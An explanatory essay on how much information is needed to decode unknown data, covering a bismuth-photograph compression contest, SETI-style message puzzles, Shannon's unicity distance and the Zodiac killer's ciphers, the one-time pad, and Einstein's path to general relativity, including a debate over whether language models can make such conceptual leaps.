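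### A photograph of bismuth

The same argument led to another contest, about a picture. One forum member had said that inferring the laws of physics from a single frame of an apple seemed barely superhuman. On this view, a patient programmer in a universe with other laws could guess that the data formed a grid and that the grid showed a three-dimensional scene. Drawing such a scene takes only geometry, and a few spheres and planes under a lamp would match the frame better than flat coloured shapes. The member also made a testable prediction about a prize contest to compress sensor data from a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. The winning programs would beat general-purpose compressors by modelling the scene, rendering it much as the original had been rendered, and adding a table of corrections.

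A sceptic then prepared a file of more than a megabyte. The solvers found a short prelude, a header, and a long run of seven-bit groups. The last bit of each group was a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s even so that a receiver can detect errors. Four groups made up one 24-bit pixel. Someone found the picture before anyone understood this layout, because the first group of each pixel held the most important bits, and those bits alone give a coarse grey image.

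They also identified the colour filter. Most digital cameras cover their sensor with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each pixel records only one colour. The data matched a mosaic with blue in the top left corner. Filling in the missing colours produced an image of bismuth, a metal whose crystals form rainbow-coloured steps, and an image search found the same stock photograph online.

One solver also worked out the noise. Each value was the original brightness, from 0 to 255, times 65,793, plus a random whole number from 0 to 1,676. Multiplying by 65,793 repeats the eight bits of the brightness value three times, which fills a 24-bit number. The random number took up only the lowest 11 bits, so the solver could remove it completely, which is not possible with noise from real sensors.

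The noise was a random choice among 1,677 values at each of 347,475 pixels. Each choice takes about 10.7 bits to record, so the noise alone takes 465,255 bytes. A general-purpose compressor reduced the rest of the picture to 276,554 bytes, so the noise made up 63% of the total. Nobody could shorten the noise without cracking the random-number generator that produced it, and noise from a real camera has no such generator.

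Knowing the layout made little difference to the final size. The best general-purpose compressor reached 713,248 bytes after the solvers rearranged the data to suit it. A program written specially for this file reached 712,439 bytes, not counting the headers, which is about 0.1% smaller. Neither program contained a description of the crystal, and the solvers recovered the picture without using or developing a physical model of the bismuth.

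### Does the best compression contain the physics?

The result counts against the idea that the best compression of a picture must contain the physics of the scene. A description of the crystal would need its shape, the thickness of the oxide film that gives it its colours, the lighting and the camera. The description would have to save more bytes than it took up, and it could save them only from the roughly 277,000 that were not noise. A program that predicts each pixel from its neighbours already exploits most of the regularity in a smooth image without that information.

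A physical model helps compression when it can be reused across many pictures. Suppose a model of the crystal takes 100,000 bytes and saves 5,000 on each photograph. It adds 95,000 bytes to the total for a single photograph and breaks even at 20. The solver who did most of the compression work thought that a three-dimensional model might be competitive given dozens or perhaps hundreds of photographs of the same piece from different angles, but not given only one.

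The claimant can fairly reply that the prediction was about simulated data with little noise and a substantial prize, whereas this contest used a web photograph and attracted a handful of volunteers. The photograph had also been compressed as a JPEG, which discards detail that people hardly notice and leaves faint blocks in the image. A better compressor for this file would probably model the JPEG process before modelling the bismuth in the picture. The solver thought that readings from a phone's motion sensors during a walk around the house would have been a better test.

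The link between compression and knowledge is easier to see in text. The claimant pointed to the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that compress the first gigabyte of Wikipedia. One of the strongest entries with public code includes rules for capital letters and a dictionary that encodes each of the top 80 words in a single byte. In a long, varied text, such knowledge saves many times more space than it takes up. Yet the claimant conceded that existing lossless photo compressors do not simulate objects in space, as this view of compression would suggest they should. For a single noisy picture, the claim is wrong as far as anyone has shown. It may well be right for a large collection of pictures, but the bismuth contest did not test that.

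Someone can also compress a file without understanding it if they lack a bridge rule linking its values to what they measure. The sceptic's example was a megabyte of telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends about itself. Anyone could compress it after noticing that a certain four bytes change slowly from one record to the next. Those bytes might be a distance in metres, or the raw output of a temperature probe, which can't be interpreted without the calibration table for that type of probe. The sceptic had built a file of mock telemetry for the contest but replaced it with the photograph, because any large file other than an image seemed impossible to solve.

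### Reading the bits and agreeing on the meaning

Heller, an astronomer at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, tried to write a message that its receivers could understand. In April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook as a pretend message from a star 50 light years away. This number is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757, so the bits fit only a few rectangles (Heller 2018, *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media*). In rows of 359 bits, they form seven black-and-white pages. The first page is a frame that marks the page size, the second lists the numbers from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 primes.

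The remaining pages are pictures with two numbers at the top, one for length and one for time. For units Heller used versions of the Planck length and Planck time, which come from combining the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant, a basic quantity of quantum physics. Page four shows a wave, and its length number, 1.6368 × 10³⁴, times the unit of 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres gives 66.3 cm, the wavelength of the supposed signal. The receiver can therefore check the unit against the signal itself. On page five, beside a picture of an alien, the same calculation gives

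6.048 × 10³⁴ × 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ m ≈ 2.45 m

which is the alien's height. Some participants noticed that Heller's units differed from the standard Planck values by a factor of about 2.5. Most could convert the numbers correctly anyway, because they had the wavelength and the travel time to calibrate against. The film of the apple offers no such yardstick.

Sixty-six teams sent in correct solutions within six weeks. The 305 messages received in that time also included wrong answers, requests for hints and insults. Heller estimates that about half of the solutions were fully independent, while the others benefited from online discussion and a spoiler. In the physics forum thread *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, collinsmark reported needing only a few hours and advised others to display the bits in a browser and change the width of the window until something appeared.

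Heller acknowledges that his six questions, such as how tall the aliens were, may have revealed what the numbers stood for. Many participants mistook the signal's 50-year travel time, given on page four, for the period of the wave. He also warns that a real message might not have a single correct interpretation.

An earlier test, in 1962, had gone worse. The American astronomer Frank Drake sent nine colleagues an early version of the message he later broadcast from the Arecibo radio telescope. Only one replied, with bits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass, so he had evidently understood that the message was a picture. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers sent Drake the correct solution.

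In *A Sign in Space*, a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis, extracting the message was completely separate from interpreting it. On 24 May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message whose content only three people knew. Volunteers had to extract it from a 4.8-gigabyte recording. According to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*, the result was an image of only 8.2 kilobytes, showing five clusters of white dots on black. The European Space Agency reports that this took a community of about 5,000 people ten days. They knew exactly when the signal would arrive, which a real receiver would not. Still, their success suggests that one of the radio astronomers was too pessimistic when he or she told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Could You Decode a Message From Aliens?*, that without knowing the file format "you pretty much can do nothing".

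After that, progress was slow. People saw star maps, Braille, Morse code and molecules in the dots, and by August they were pursuing about 30 ideas. De Paulis thought there were too many for anyone to follow any of them through.

Ken Chaffin, a retired software developer, and his daughter Keli solved the message in June 2024, more than a year after its transmission. They treated the dots as the starting state of a cellular automaton, as instructions in the message's header suggested. The SETI Institute (2024), a Californian organisation that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, published their description. The automaton divides the grid into two-by-two blocks, which shift between steps. In every block with exactly one dot, the dot moves a quarter turn to the next corner, and other blocks stay as they are. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots form diagrams of five amino acids, the building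 blocks of proteins, for a single frame. Choosing one step out of 6,625 gives a solver only about 13 bits of freedom, far too few to make five correct molecules appear by chance.

Chaffin could recognise the diagrams because he knew the conventions of chemistry. He told DePaulis (2024), in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, that clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots represent hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen by their proton counts, and that single and double lines represent bonds. Each element has the same number of protons everywhere in the universe, but this way of drawing bonds comes from human textbooks.

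The designers confirmed the amino acids, and AccuWeather's *Alien-like signal from 2023 has been decoded* reported that the participants still could not agree on what they represented. De Paulis had deliberately left the interpretation open, so there was no fixed meaning to agree on, and the disagreement is poor evidence that alien meanings are unknowable. It does illustrate that a file can be fully decoded without anyone knowing why the sender chose its content.

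### Finding the dimensions automatically

Heller's prime factors were a clue to the width of the picture. The computer scientist Hector Zenil and his colleagues developed a method that needs no such clues. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes how the method tries every arrangement of the bits, in two, three or more dimensions, and scores how orderly each one is. For local order, it cuts the arrangement into small patches and counts how many tiny programs, from a catalogue of trillions, would produce each patch. For global order, it measures how far an image compressor can shrink the whole arrangement. An arrangement with the wrong width looks like noise and scores badly on both measures.

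On a version of the Arecibo message enlarged to 138 pixels wide, the score peaked sharply at 138. The original has 1,679 bits and is 23 pixels wide, and that width still stood out after the researchers flipped a quarter of the bits. A bit with a one-in-four chance of being wrong still carries about 0.19 bits of information, so the whole message keeps about 317 bits, far more than the fewer than eight needed to pick one width out of 200.

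Zenil told Hutson that any message that is not completely random encodes the space in which its sender meant it to appear. The claim became the title of a later paper from his group, *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (2024). The claim is too strong if it covers compressed messages, because good compression removes the regularities that the scores depend on. The method seems to work well for uncompressed images, and it also found the right format for an audio file and a three-dimensional medical scan. The method does not identify the shapes, and Hutson notes that one of them might be an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

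### Why the solved files were solvable

The solvers shared many conventions with the people who wrote the files, including 64-bit numbers, parity bits, colour filters and chemists' diagrams. In each case, years of experience had given the solvers the right hypothesis, and they needed the data only to confirm it.

The files also had little noise, or noise that could be removed cleanly. In the contest with 2,095 numbers, every number had about 16 significant digits, so when the product of two numbers plus one exactly equalled a third, the match provided roughly 50 bits of evidence. If every number had been accurate to only 1%, about 20,000 of the file's roughly 2.2 million pairs would have matched any given number by accident, and the real relationship would have been hard to pick out.

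It mattered as much that the file was complete. The rule combines neighbouring numbers, and a file with only every tenth number would have contained no two neighbours. The bismuth file also contained the whole image, and Heller's message had no gaps.

Finally, the solvers could check their progress. A commenter on *Challenge* advised puzzle-makers to leave a recognisable regularity in every layer of a file, so that solvers can tell when they have decoded it correctly. If a file has ten layers with a thousand possibilities each, someone who can confirm each layer separately needs at most 10,000 tries, but someone who can recognise only the final result may need up to 10³⁰. The seven-bit groups in the bismuth file, with their parity bits, provided this kind of check.

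The grids in Yudkowsky's story are noiseless, uncompressed and complete, and successive frames show the same objects, so most of these conditions hold there too. The main thing missing is shared conventions. His scientists make up for that with decades of work, which could plausibly be enough to find the layout of the grid. They then infer how the objects move, which none of the contests with pictures required. The closest thing to a law of motion that anyone recovered was the rule behind the 2,095 numbers, and that file contained every step.

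## Ciphers too short to solve

For many ciphers, people can calculate in advance how much data they will need to decode a message, which they rarely know for an unknown file. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter or symbol, always the same one. The replacement table is the key. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 = 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying one takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits.

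The codebreaker gets those bits from the redundancy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. In ordinary English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because earlier letters make the next one partly predictable. The other 3.2 bits per letter are redundancy, which a codebreaker can use to check guesses.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), calculated how much text this check needs. A string of N letters can take 2^(4.7N) forms, of which only about 2^(1.5N) are sensible English. A wrong key therefore produces sensible English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2N). With 2^88 keys to try, the expected number of wrong keys that pass is

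2^(88 − 3.2N)

This falls below one when N reaches 88 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. The general formula for this length, the unicity distance, is

unicity distance = H(K) / D

where H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in bits and D is the redundancy per letter. Experience with real puzzles agrees. According to Shannon, a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always has a single solution, while with 20 letters it is usually easy to find several.

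### Why very short texts need more

The figure of 28 is an average. In a simple substitution, the symbols are arbitrary, so only the pattern of repeated letters matters. A message with many repeats can be solved from fewer letters than one with few. Shannon estimated that an eight-letter cryptogram is compatible with about an eighth of all reasonable English sequences of that length, because eight letters seldom contain more than one repeat.

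The formula also underestimates how many letters are needed when the text is very short. Shannon showed this with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. It has 26 keys, or 4.7 bits, so the formula predicts a solution after one and a half letters. He opened a book at random, started partway through the word "increases", and calculated the probability of each possible reading as he added letters.

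| Letters seen | True text | Its probability | Most probable wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3% | E, 13% |
| 2 | CR | 4% | TI, 28% |
| 3 | CRE | 11% | PER, 44% |
| 4 | CREA | 37% | PERN, 63% |
| 5 | CREAS | 100% | none |

A perfect reasoner would have favored the wrong text until the fifth letter. The redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter applies only in the middle of a longer text, where earlier letters help predict the next one. Joachim von zur Gathen's *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* puts the information in a single letter without context at about 4.1 bits, which leaves a redundancy of only 0.6 bits.

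Another correction lowers the estimate. A 28-letter message may use only 14 or so different letters, and the codebreaker does not need the rest of the table, so the part of the key that matters is nearer 60 bits than 88. Shannon allowed for both effects and arrived at about 27 letters. This is close to 28 partly by luck, because he also used a lower redundancy, 2.3 bits per letter, which would have given 38 letters without the corrections.

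### The Zodiac killer's long ciphers

In 1968 and 1969, a man who called himself Zodiac murdered five people in the San Francisco Bay Area and boasted about it in letters to newspapers. Nobody has identified him. He also sent four ciphers, now named after their lengths: Z408, Z340, Z13 and Z32.

*The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke, 2024) covers the history of all four Zodiac ciphers. Z408 is a homophonic substitution, in which common letters have several symbols each to hide how often they occur. It has 54 symbols, and each could stand for any of 26 letters, so the key is at most 54 × 4.7 ≈ 254 bits and the unicity distance is about 80 letters. The cipher is five times that length. Zodiac mailed it on 31 July 1969, and by 8 August Donald and Bettye Harden had sent a solution to the San Francisco Chronicle. In the message, Zodiac wrote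 that he would not give his name because people would try to stop him. The last 18 letters of the solution are gibberish.

Z340 took 51 years to solve. Zodiac used 63 symbols this time and also scrambled the order of the letters. Within each of two blocks of nine rows, the next letter is usually one row down and two columns to the right, like a knight's move in chess. The last two rows form a third block, with some words written backwards. Von zur Gathen adds up the uncertainty in this system: 296 bits for the table of symbols, 15 for the division into blocks, 8 for the step and 244 for up to 25 misspellings and other irregularities. These 563 bits give a unicity distance of 152 symbols, and the table alone gives 80. The cipher has 340 symbols, so it always contained more than enough information to determine the solution.

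The scrambling added only about 23 bits to the key, which seven more letters of English would offset. But it defeated the usual search method, in which a codebreaker guesses a table, changes it a little, and keeps the change if the result looks more like English. When the letters are in the wrong order, even the right table gives gibberish, so no change seems to help. In 1969 the FBI tried the Z408 key, several reading directions, and words that Zodiac had used before, without success.

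David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke announced the solution to a Zodiac Killer cipher in December 2020. *Zodiac Killer Cipher Solved* (Schneier, 2020) reports that Blake devised about 650,000 possible reading orders, which the team ran through Van Eycke's codebreaking program. The program can solve up to 200 homophonic ciphers per second on a modern computer, so at that speed a pass through all 650,000 would take less than an hour. The full solution took much longer because the pass gave only a few clues, and the team still had to sort out the blocks and Zodiac's mistakes. The FBI confirmed the result.

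### Thirteen symbols for a name

On 20 April 1970, Zodiac sent the Chronicle a letter with the words "My name is" followed by 13 symbols. If each different symbol gets a number, the line reads

1 2 3 4 5 6 5 7 5 8 3 1 7

In both simple and homophonic substitution ciphers, a symbol always stands for the same letter. The name must therefore have the same letter in places 1 and 12, in 3 and 11, in 8 and 13, and in 5, 7 and 9, which makes five matches. Two letters picked at random from English text are the same about one time in 15, so a random name has all five matches about once in 15⁵ ≈ 760,000 tries. The repeats therefore provide about 19.5 bits of information about the name.

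Alex Baber, an amateur codebreaker, started from 71 million candidate names, according to *Amateur Codebreaker Says Zodiac Cipher Names 'Marvin Merrill'* (Particle.news). Choosing among them takes 26 bits, 6.5 more than the cipher provides, so about 93 names should fit by chance. If those are all equally probable, Fano's inequality means that even a perfect reasoner would pick the wrong one 92 times out of 93. Under a simple substitution, the eight symbols must also stand for eight different letters, which leaves perhaps ten names. These numbers are rough because vowels and consonants tend to alternate in names, and places 5, 7 and 9 probably match more often than the estimate allows.

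Zodiac also made mistakes. Von zur Gathen counts 11 misspelt or miscoded letters in Z340, and at that rate about a third of 13-letter names would contain an error. A solver who tolerates one wrong letter has about 7,000 names to choose from. Alfred E. Neuman, the mascot of Mad magazine, has 13 letters and passes four of the five tests.

Baber's own answer, "Marvin Merrill", fails all five. Fox News reports in *Zodiac Killer may be tied to Black Dahlia case after ‘code cracked’* that he reached it by assuming that Zodiac had both substituted the letters and rearranged them in a 2-by-7 grid. The name is reportedly an alias of a man on the suspect list for the 1947 murder of Elizabeth Short, known as the Black Dahlia. Hodel (2026) objects in *Z13 Reality Check* that a valid solution has to follow the pattern of repeats. Hodel, a former detective, is not neutral because he has long accused his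 own father of the murders, but anyone can check the pattern.

Allowing the letters to go in any order removes most of the constraint, because a name then only needs one letter that occurs three times, three that occur twice and four that occur once. "Marvin Merrill" has exactly these counts, but so do about one in 44 random strings of 13 letters. At that rate, 1.6 million of the 71 million candidates would fit, and the number is probably higher because real names favour common letters. A 2-by-7 grid allows fewer rearrangements, so the real number depends on how many grids and routes Baber would have accepted.

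Baber told Fox News that a former codebreaker at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had found the key to be the word "Elizabeth". A meaningful keyword is better evidence than an arbitrary table, but its value depends on how many keywords and cipher systems people tried before finding one that worked. *Zodiac dosyasında deprem*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster Halk TV, says that the 18 unexplained letters of Z408 yield the same name once the researchers remove filler letters. There are 8,568 ways to keep 13 letters out of 18, so a solver has about 13 bits of freedom before rearranging any letters. Ed Giorgio, a former senior NSA codebreaker, argues that two independent ciphers are unlikely to produce the same name by coincidence. This argument would be strong if neither search had started from the name, but someone who already has a name in mind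 can keep trying methods until one produces it.

*A Vigenère Solution to the Zodiac Killer's Z13 Cipher* (2026) arrives at a different name, deciphering the 13 symbols as "My name is Leigh" with a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that a keyword determines. Oranchak and his co-authors point out that people have proposed many thousands of solutions to Z13, and that nobody can generally prove them wrong. ScienceBlogs' *Is the second Zodiac Killer message a fake* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about both Z13 and Z32, in which Zodiac claimed to have hidden the location of a bomb.

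Claims to have identified the Zodiac killer continue to appear. On 30 October 2026, the Hungarian site Index published Králl's *Az AI megfejtette ki volt a Zodiákus gyilkos* (2026), whose title means "AI has worked out who the Zodiac killer was". The article says only that AI has "allegedly" revealed him. No solution to Z13 has general acceptance.

### The one-time pad

A cipher can also be designed so that no amount of text is enough to solve it. In a one-time pad, every letter of the message has its own random shift, from 0 to 25 places, and the list of shifts is used only once. Suppose someone intercepts KTBXF. The message is ALICE if the shifts, written as letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, are KITVB, and PETER if they are VPITO. Every five-letter text has exactly one list of shifts that turns it into KTBXF, and all the lists are equally likely.

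Shannon called this property perfect secrecy and proved that it requires at least as many possible keys as messages. The intercepted letters are equally likely under every plaintext, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior equals the prior. The formula for the unicity distance gives the same result, because each letter adds 3.2 bits of redundancy but 4.7 bits of new key, and the gap between them grows with every letter. Even a superintelligence would learn only the length of the message.

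This depends on the shifts being random. Some people have used a passage from a book as the key, the list of shifts. The message and the key are then both English, and each carries about 1.5 bits per letter. Together they carry 3 bits, less than the 4.7 bits each intercepted letter can hold. Shannon notes that codebreakers can usually solve such ciphers.

### Enough information, but no way to search

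Modern ciphers lack perfect secrecy in Shannon's sense, yet nobody can break them. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, can use a 128-bit key. By Shannon's formula, 128 / 3.2 = 40 letters of English are enough to determine the key. Computers usually store a letter in 8 bits, which adds redundancy, so about 20 letters may be enough. But a machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years to try half of the possible keys.

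Key size alone does not explain this. Shannon calculated that a machine testing one key per microsecond would need trillions of years to try all 26! keys of a simple substitution, yet people solve these puzzles with a pencil. They test parts of the key separately. For example, they can use a symbol's frequency and neighbours to help judge whether it stands for E. Ideally, each test would halve the remaining keys, and 88 tests would be enough.

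Shannon therefore advised designers to make each small part of the message depend on a large part of the key. In a modern cipher, a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct gives output that looks as random as any other wrong key's, so a codebreaker cannot tell that the key is close. No publicly known method is much faster than trying every key.

However, nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. A 128-bit cipher is safe only as long as nobody finds a shortcut, unlike a one-time pad, which no reasoner can break. Z340 looked hopeless for half a century because codebreakers did not know how to search 23 bits of possibilities. A much better mathematician might also find a weakness in a modern cipher, although its designers tried to leave none and many experts have looked for one.

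### What outside knowledge is worth

Codebreakers usually also know who sent a ciphertext and what the sender is likely to write about, which can make up for missing text. Shannon mentions "probable words", which a codebreaker expects to find in a particular message. Oranchak and his co-authors describe a document, supposedly from the NSA, in which someone tried the phrase "another slave" at different positions in Z340. In a simple substitution, a correct guess at that phrase fixes ten letters of the table, or 44 of its 88 bits. The phrase can start in 17 places in a 28-letter message, so finding the right one takes about 4 bits, which leaves a net gain of about 40. The guess didn't help with Z340 because the letters were out of order.

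Knowledge about the key helps in the same way. If someone generates a 128-bit key from a password on a list of a billion common ones, the uncertainty about the key drops to 30 bits, and an ordinary computer can search the list. With a one-time pad, the ciphertext adds nothing to what an interceptor already knows about the message. A spy who was 90% sure that the message said "yes" rather than "non" is still 90% sure after intercepting it.

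Z13 is the case where outside knowledge could matter most. Suppose the police had drawn up a list of 1,000 suspects with 13-letter names before anyone looked at the cipher. Narrowing 71 million names to 1,000 provides 16 bits, and the cipher's 19.5 bits would then be more than enough to single out one of them. The chance that any innocent person on the list passes all five tests would be about 1 in 760. If the solver allows one wrong letter, that chance rises to about one in ten. If the letters may go in any order, about 23 innocent names would fit. This assumes that Zodiac put his real name in the cipher, although he had written in Z408 that he would not.

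## How Einstein reached general relativity

When Albert Einstein developed general relativity, he had the results of two centuries of experiments, in the form of other people's theories. This makes him a weaker example of inferring a great deal from very little data than he first appears. He is the standard example because, when he completed the theory in November 1915, astronomers knew of only one clear conflict with Newton's theory of gravity, a small drift in the orbit of Mercury.

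### The evidence behind a hunch

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington led the 1919 eclipse expeditions that tested the theory. Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, a student, said that she asked Einstein what he would have done if the result had gone against him, and that he replied that he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this reply in his 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, though in his version a journalist asks the question.

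Suppose there are 100 million possible theories, all equally probable at first. Since log₂ 100,000,000 is about 26.6, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to make the right one more probable than all the others together. If a wrong theory has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test, passing it provides about 20 bits of evidence and leaves about a hundred candidates. Raising the right theory's probability above 99% takes about 34 bits.

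Yudkowsky argues that a scientist needs evidence to arrive at the right hunch, not only to test it afterwards. A brain with 19 bits of evidence cannot reliably pick out one theory in a million, consciously or not. So by the time Einstein wrote down the right equations, he must have had enough evidence to single them out. Yudkowsky adds that Einstein is unlikely to have had only just enough. If general relativity took 29.3 bits to find, it would be a strange coincidence for him to have come across exactly 29.5 in his reading. And since brains use evidence inefficiently, he probably had far more than an ideal reasoner would need.

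In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could have just been lucky. Yudkowsky answered that physicists do not propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Some arithmetic supports him. If ten physicists with equally good evidence propose ten different theories and one is right, luck accounts for log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of the bits needed to identify the right theory, and the other 23 or so must have come from evidence.

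But those 3.3 bits matter a great deal for confidence, because each of the ten physicists should give their own theory a probability of about 10%, not 99%. Yudkowsky's argument is good evidence that Einstein knew a lot, but much weaker evidence that he was justified in being sure.

### Eight years and one wrong theory

In 1907, Johannes Stark, the editor of a physics yearbook, commissioned Einstein to review special relativity. In this theory, which Einstein had published in 1905, the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. Most of physics fitted into the theory easily, but gravity did not, because Newton's gravitational force acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence travels faster than light.

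*Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) describes how Einstein first tried to write a simple theory of gravity that was consistent with his 1905 theory of special relativity. In the resulting theories, a body's downward acceleration depended on its horizontal speed and its internal energy, so a hot or spinning body would fall at a different rate from a cold or still one. This contradicted the old observation that all bodies fall at the same rate.

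Einstein then assumed that every physical process, not only falling, happens the same way in a laboratory accelerating steadily through empty space as in one at rest in a uniform gravitational field. This assumption, the equivalence principle, let him calculate what happens in the accelerating laboratory and apply the result to gravity. For example, a light ray that crosses the accelerating laboratory hits the far wall slightly lower than it would without the acceleration, so gravity must bend light. He also found that gravity slows clocks.

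By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields, but it violated the conservation of momentum. Several masses fixed to a rigid frame could have set themselves in motion. He solved this by making the source of gravity

density of matter + energy density of the gravitational field

so that gravity itself produces more gravity, as it does in the final theory. But in the corrected version the equivalence principle held only in infinitely small regions, and Einstein admitted that he had found the change hard to accept.

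Later that year his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, introduced him to a calculus for curved spaces that two Italian mathematicians, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita, had published in 1901. Einstein now described gravity with ten numbers at every point of space and time. Together they form the metric, which converts differences in position and time into distances and durations. He still lacked the field equations, which describe how matter determines the metric.

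Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, follows the search through Einstein's notebook. Sometimes Einstein started from physical requirements, such as the conservation of energy and momentum and agreement with Newton's theory where gravity is weak, and then checked the mathematical form. At other times he started from expressions that were natural in the new calculus and then checked the physics. He and Grossmann considered equations based on Riemann's measure of curvature, the route that modern textbooks take, but rejected them because they seemed to disagree with Newton's theory in weak fields. The test was wrong because Einstein had assumed that weak gravity leaves the geometry of space flat, whereas in the final theory it curves space as well as time. Historians still debate which other misconceptions played a part.

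The draft that the two men published in 1913 contained nearly everything in the final theory except the right field equations. It accounted for only about 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's drift, which was not yet a serious objection, because no other theory did better. In September 1915 Einstein found that it also failed for a rotating system of coordinates. He wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that his mind was "too set in a deep rut" to find the mistake. In November he went back to the expressions that the calculus suggested and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The third, on 18 November, explained Mercury's drift in full. The fourth, on 25 November, gave the field equations, which in modern notation are

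R_μν − ½ R g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

Here g_μν is the metric, R_μν and R are measures of curvature calculated from it, and T_μν describes the energy, momentum and pressure of matter.

The 1913 draft is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. In March 1914 Einstein told his friend Michele Besso that he no longer doubted the theory, whether or not an eclipse that summer confirmed it. He meant the draft, which predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. The outbreak of war stopped Freundlich's expedition to photograph the eclipse from the Crimea. Good photographs would have refuted the draft. If Einstein was as confident in the wrong equations as in the right ones, we can infer little from his confidence about how much evidence he had.

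### Was there anything to learn from?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein reached general relativity by abduction, the invention of an explanation for a surprising fact, and not by inference from data. He distinguishes abduction from induction, which finds general rules in many cases, and deduction, which derives consequences from premises. He argues that induction had almost nothing to work on, because Newton's laws were extremely accurate and astronomers blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A learning program improves by reducing the gap between its predictions and the observations. With the data of 1907 that gap was close to zero, so nothing would have pushed the program towards curved spacetime. The eclipse results arrived only after the theory was complete.

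Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly have derived the field equations from Einstein's premises, but could not have come up with the premises themselves. He traces the equivalence principle to a physical simulation Einstein ran in his mind, starting from the thought that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity.

He also anticipates the reply that Einstein was looking for a shorter description that covered inertia and gravity together. He answers that the simplicity was visible only afterwards. Along the way, Einstein tried and abandoned equations more complicated than Newton's, and a program that preferred short descriptions might have added Vulcan instead.

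The argument about the gap considers only Newton's mistakes. Under Bayes' theorem, a theory that predicts a fact can also gain support over rivals that are consistent with the fact but leave it to chance. Newton's gravity and the theory of electromagnetism also conflicted in a way that no table of prediction errors would show, because each fitted its own data very well but they could not both be exactly true. Zahavy concedes that a program might find this contradiction, much as it would find a bug in code, but he doubts that it could choose the right axioms to resolve it.

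His argument about how Einstein reached the theory is better. Between 1907 and 1915, Einstein's equations were usually more complicated than Newton's and no more accurate, so a program that accepted only improvements would have stopped at Newton's. This is a real difficulty for the search, but it does not show that the data lacked the information.

Zahavy's case for bodily imagination has also met with objections. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) cite the German physicist Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Classical theory had given an infinite answer for a finite quantity, and Planck changed the assumptions without imagining falling bodies. His work is a good counterexample to the claim that a discovery of this kind needs a body. Balani and Panda also present it as discovery without data, but it is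 a poor example of that, because Planck found his formula in October 1900 by fitting new measurements of heat radiation made in Berlin, and looked for a derivation afterwards.

It is still unclear whether a language model can do anything comparable. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks the jump into four steps and reports tests of the first two. In tests of the second, models sometimes gave the correct answer when the stated constraints ruled out the answer they would normally give. The last two steps are defined but not yet measured.

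### The measurements inside the premises

Zahavy lists seven requirements Einstein had settled on by 1913, most of which rest on older measurements. Agreement with Newton in weak fields and the general form of the equations come from planetary astronomy. The idea that energy is a source of gravity, and the mathematical object that describes it, come from special relativity, and so from experiments on electricity and light. The equivalence principle and the rule that falling bodies follow the straightest possible paths depend on the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate. Only the requirement that all states of motion, including accelerated ones, be equivalent was mainly a philosophical conviction.

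*Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery* (Norton, 1995) describes this way of working, in which a theorist uses one requirement after another to narrow down a "chaos of possibilities". By that description, Einstein was learning from data.

Equal fall is the easiest of these to put a number on. It requires a body's gravitational mass, which gravity pulls on, to equal its inertial mass, which resists acceleration. According to Zahavy, Newton showed with pendulums that the two agree to about one part in 10³, Laplace improved this to 10⁷, and the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös reached 10⁹. Suppose that the ratio of the two masses could have been anything between 0 and 2, with every value equally probable. The chance of finding it within one part in 10⁹ of 1 is

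2 × 10⁻⁹ / 2 = 10⁻⁹

so a theory that requires exact equality gains log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits, over one that leaves the ratio open. Newton's pendulums alone give 10 bits and Laplace's figure gives 23. Einstein later recalled that he had believed in the equality before he knew about Eötvös's experiments, so in 1907 he was probably using one of the smaller amounts.

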